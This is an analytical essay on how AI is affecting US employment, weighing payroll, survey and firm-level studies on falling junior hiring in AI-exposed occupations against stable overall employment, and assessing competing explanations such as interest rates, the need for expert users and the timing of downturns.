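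Analysts disagree about whether the labour market is healthy. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients the country is near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the November report "shockingly weak". Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so the average worker's pay bought less. This counts against Weinberg's view, because employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to pay them more.

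None of these totals separates jobs that AI can do from jobs it can't, but job openings can be roughly divided by industry. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services, which Axios calls vulnerable to AI, led the rise in October. Employers in these fields would probably not advertise more jobs if AI were already replacing most of their staff. But openings don't always lead to hires, and the number of people hired across the economy fell by 104,000 that month, according to *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (EconoTimes, 2026). AI also makes advertisements quicker to write, and may lead employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

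### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated how many white-collar jobs there would be now if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend. They projected about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is 1.5 million lower, or about 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers are holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

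The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Because the labour supply has grown more slowly than it did before the pandemic, employers probably could not have filled that many posts even without AI. The date chosen for the fall of 700,000 also matters, because by early 2023 many companies had hired more office staff than they needed. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers themselves name this pandemic hiring and higher interest rates as possible causes.

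Job advertisements provide more specific evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while across the wider economy it hardly changed. The fall is modest, far smaller than a loss of half of entry-level jobs, but it affects the group that theories of codified knowledge and junior training predict would be affected.

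### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can follow that group directly in payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which the main analysis scores using GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks. It then compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

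| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | about −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

The first two rows show no sign of mass displacement. Even the most exposed occupations employ more people than before ChatGPT. Employment is weak only among young workers, and in the same occupations it has grown among people aged 35 to 49.

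The paper's figure of 19 per cent compares the change in young people's employment in exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones, though news reports often quote it as the share of exposed jobs that young people have lost. If each group of occupations had employed 100 young workers in November 2022, the exposed group would now employ 89 and the less exposed group 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

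By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened. Comparing the paper's successive headline figures gives a different impression of the pace, because the earlier ones, 13 and then 16 per cent, came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since replaced that model with the simpler comparison.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. The rate at which young people leave these occupations has fallen since 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. It should have risen if firms were dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI. However, Hyman and colleagues studied benefit claims in California and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

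Changes in employment also seem to depend on how people use AI in an occupation. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude as automation, where the user hands over the task, or as collaborative use, where the user works on it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. The difference was about 4 points among those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero among those over 40. Occupations with more collaborative use had slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

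The researchers also scored occupations for codified and tacit knowledge. They based the first score mainly on the formal education a job requires, and the second on the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge mattered more, while employment of experienced workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. Both patterns fit the idea that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks and helps them use what they learn from practice. However, only the pattern for experienced workers remains when the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The slower entry-level growth may therefore reflect a problem in graduate occupations other than AI.

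Base pay has barely responded to AI. Starting salaries for young people show no clear relationship with AI exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed jobs. In the short run, employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its pay. The weak response also makes it hard to tell whether AI is removing the expert or the inexpert part of these jobs, since the two would push pay in opposite directions.

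### Three reasons for caution about the payroll figures

Controlling for education weakens the result most. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. It falls to 9 points and is only weakly significant once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a second sample, of firms observed since 2021 instead of 2018, the same control reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

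Whether to make this adjustment depends on why graduate jobs are doing badly. If recent graduates learned less during the pandemic and employers noticed, education is a separate cause, and leaving it out exaggerates the effect of AI. If employers want fewer graduates because AI can now do what university taught them, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The true association could lie anywhere between the two estimates. Among occupations with few graduates, those more exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so education can't be the whole explanation.

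The second problem is that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did relatively well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and then fell back. The relative position of young people in the most exposed jobs peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018 and 2019 level, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, but the other 17 came after late 2022, when a return to normal should have already ended.

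ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and occupations more exposed to AI. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure could easily be due to chance. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the government weighted its survey may explain some of the disagreement. Young people who would once have joined ADP's larger clients may also now be working for small firms outside the sample, in which case the payroll data would show a job loss that did not occur in the economy as a whole.

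Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they add that estimates that account for hiring across each firm now depend more on how they set up the analysis. ADP helps fund the researchers' laboratory, but it can review the paper only for confidential information.

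### The graduates of summer 2026

If employers have stopped hiring beginners, 2026 university graduates should have had more trouble finding work. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had said he worried that their unemployment might be the highest in years. Fairlie and Wu tested this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, by looking at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying.

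New graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because many of them start looking for work at once. Comparing August with the previous March would therefore show a sharp rise every year. Fairlie and Wu instead compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers and found no spike. They also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, two groups that a generally weak economy would also have affected.

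The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, such as a graduate who has given up after 200 unanswered applications. Fairlie and Wu added these people, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". The adjusted rate was nearly two points higher but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The result is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' prospects, but the survey interviews so few people in this narrow group that its noisy estimates could have missed a smaller effect. The payroll gap had reached 15 per cent by July 2025, so if AI was making it harder for graduates to find work then, the earlier summers used for comparison already include part of the damage. Young people without degrees are an imperfect comparison group, because the payroll data show that exposed occupations with few graduates have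 lost young workers too.

Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to occupations that people can do from home. Managers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work explained little of the gap in their payroll data. They also discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much more.

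### Occupations, workers and firms

Other researchers have looked for disruption in the mix of occupations. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution asked how many workers would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If the share of workers in occupation *i* was *a*ᵢ before and is *b*ᵢ now, the answer is

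½ × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

The index measures how much the mix of occupations has changed. If an economy goes from 50 per cent clerks and 50 per cent nurses to 45 per cent clerks and 55 per cent nurses, the index is 5 per cent. The researchers saw no discernible disruption in the United States. Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, the American mix had changed only slightly faster than it did when the internet spread, and some of that change had started before the release.

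The change in the payroll data would barely move this index. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. An 11 per cent fall in the number of young workers in those jobs is therefore less than 0.7 per cent of all employment. Even if everyone affected had moved to another occupation, the index would have risen by less than a percentage point. It can be used to rule out a general upheaval, but it is a poor measure of changes in one age group.

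For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark about their use of chatbots in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Workers who adopted chatbots earned the same as similar workers who hadn't, and their hours didn't change. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

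One reason is that the chatbots saved users only about 3 per cent of their time. That would raise output per worker by about 3 per cent, so with the formula and elasticities from the last section, employment would rise or fall by only about 1.5 per cent. Gains that small couldn't cause mass unemployment even if employers used them to cut jobs. However, the study predates the spread of agents. It also mostly covers people who already had jobs, so a firm that kept all its staff but cancelled its next intake of trainees would not look very different in it.

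Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied that intake in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using career histories and job advertisements covering some 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to that at other firms, while senior employment at adopters kept rising. As in the payroll data, the cause was slower hiring rather than more departures.

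The timing raises a doubt about this result, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and few firms could have reorganised junior work around it. Firms may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Or the firms quickest to seek AI specialists may have been technology-minded companies that had hired too many juniors in 2021 and would have cut back anyway. Comparing adopters with other firms can't separate these possibilities, because adoption wasn't random.

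### Why the findings can all be true

Junior hiring can fall without raising unemployment. Suppose 1,000 graduates apply for jobs exposed to AI each summer. In an earlier year, 700 get one, 230 take other work and 70 remain unemployed. Now exposed employers hire only 570, but 360 graduates find other work and 70 are again unemployed. Exposed hiring has fallen by 19 per cent, while the unemployment rate is 7 per cent in both years. The 130 graduates who would previously have become analysts or programmers may be earning less and learning less in other work, even though the unemployment rate and the number of graduates in work are unchanged.

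The growth in less exposed jobs for young people is consistent with some of them taking these jobs instead of more exposed ones. In the ADP sample, this growth did not fully offset the losses, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell slightly. Others may have found work at smaller firms or returned to university, and Fairlie and Wu exclude anyone still studying.

The studies also cover different periods and people. The Danish surveys end in 2024 and mostly cover established workers using chatbots. The payroll data run to June 2026 and show an effect only among young workers. These findings are compatible, and in both sources experienced workers have so far kept their jobs. The size of the national loss of junior jobs is still in dispute, though, because the payroll data and the government survey show very different results for the same years.

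### Competing explanations for stable employment

Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that employment has stayed stable because AI's abilities are uneven and because it needs expert users. A job disappears only if AI can do all of it, or if the remaining tasks no longer justify a post. Employers need people who know the work as long as someone has to spot the AI's mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Code records only partly support the claim that AI needs expert users, because novices did much worse than everyone else but intermediate users did almost as well as experts.

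McCrory's explanation fits the contrast between young and experienced workers better than the theory that AI replaces everybody. It would also make Amodei's forecast compatible with the current figures if the need for expert users turns out to be temporary. In that case, we would expect employment among experienced workers to start falling first in occupations where newer models need the least guidance. The payroll data up to June 2026 show no such change, though they end in the month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

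Goldman Sachs argued in November 2026 that AI will not displace workers until a downturn. Dismissing good staff in a growing economy is expensive and risky, because the firm may need them again and struggle to get them back. In a recession it has to cut costs anyway, and it may find afterwards that AI can do enough of the work that it doesn't need to rehire. Earlier automation offers a precedent. Jaimovich and Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that essentially all the loss of routine jobs in recent decades occurred in downturns.

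If Goldman is right, today's low layoffs are a poor guide to how many jobs are at risk. But that view cannot be tested while the economy keeps growing. Even a recession would not settle the question at once, because layoffs would rise with or without AI. Economists would need to see whether occupations exposed to AI lost more jobs than in earlier recessions of similar depth, and whether those jobs came back.

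Others blame interest rates, which started to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive borrowing makes firms cautious about hiring, which affects beginners first because they don't already have jobs. This probably explains part of the general slowdown in hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also lists high interest rates and inflation among the pressures on employers. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for why exposed occupations in particular have stopped hiring young people. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap went from 17.9 points to 17.8. However, their measure is based on how jobs responded to interest rates before 2020, and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected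 office work.

The investor Marc Andreessen said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting, and that companies were using it as an excuse. The timing gives his claim some support, because roughly four-fifths of the payroll gap had opened by July 2025, shortly after METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced programmers down. But AI had been helping with simpler work, such as customer support and short pieces of writing, since 2023, and that is closer to what many juniors do. Firms may also act on what they expect from AI. A manager who believes a tool will soon do a trainee's work can cancel the vacancy years before the tool is ready.

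National productivity figures don't resolve the question. Rainey reports Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas as saying that job growth has become slow and productivity growth is making up for more of the shortfall. Anything that reduces hiring without reducing output, from immigration policy to caution about interest rates, will raise output per hour. Spending on AI can also increase output before anyone uses the AI, because building data centres employs people and counts towards economic output. Rainey attributes some of November's growth in manufacturing jobs to this investment.

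| Explanation | How well it fits the data so far | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI still needs knowledgeable users | Fits stable employment of experienced workers | Their employment as models need less guidance |
| Displacement waits for a downturn | Fits low layoffs, but so do the others | Whether exposed jobs return after a recession |
| High interest rates | Fits slow hiring overall, less well the gap by AI exposure | Hiring of young people after rates fall |
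| AI has not raised productivity much | Fits the Danish results and the early start of the gap | Output and hiring at firms that use the latest agents |
| Worse education or remote work | Fits part of the gap, by a disputed amount | Cohorts whose schooling the pandemic did not disrupt |

The data already distinguish some of these explanations from a general collapse in employment, which would have produced more layoffs and higher unemployment. They also cast doubt on interest rates as the main cause of the gap among young workers. For experienced workers, the data can't yet distinguish between the explanations in the first, second and fourth rows of the table, because all three predict that these workers keep their jobs while the economy grows.

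The most useful missing evidence would link workers' employment records to how their own employers use AI. ADP removes firms' names before researchers see its data, so they cannot make this link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19 per cent in the states that use it most, and fell least in the states that use it least. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but the high-use states may also have more of the technology and office employers that hired heavily during the pandemic.
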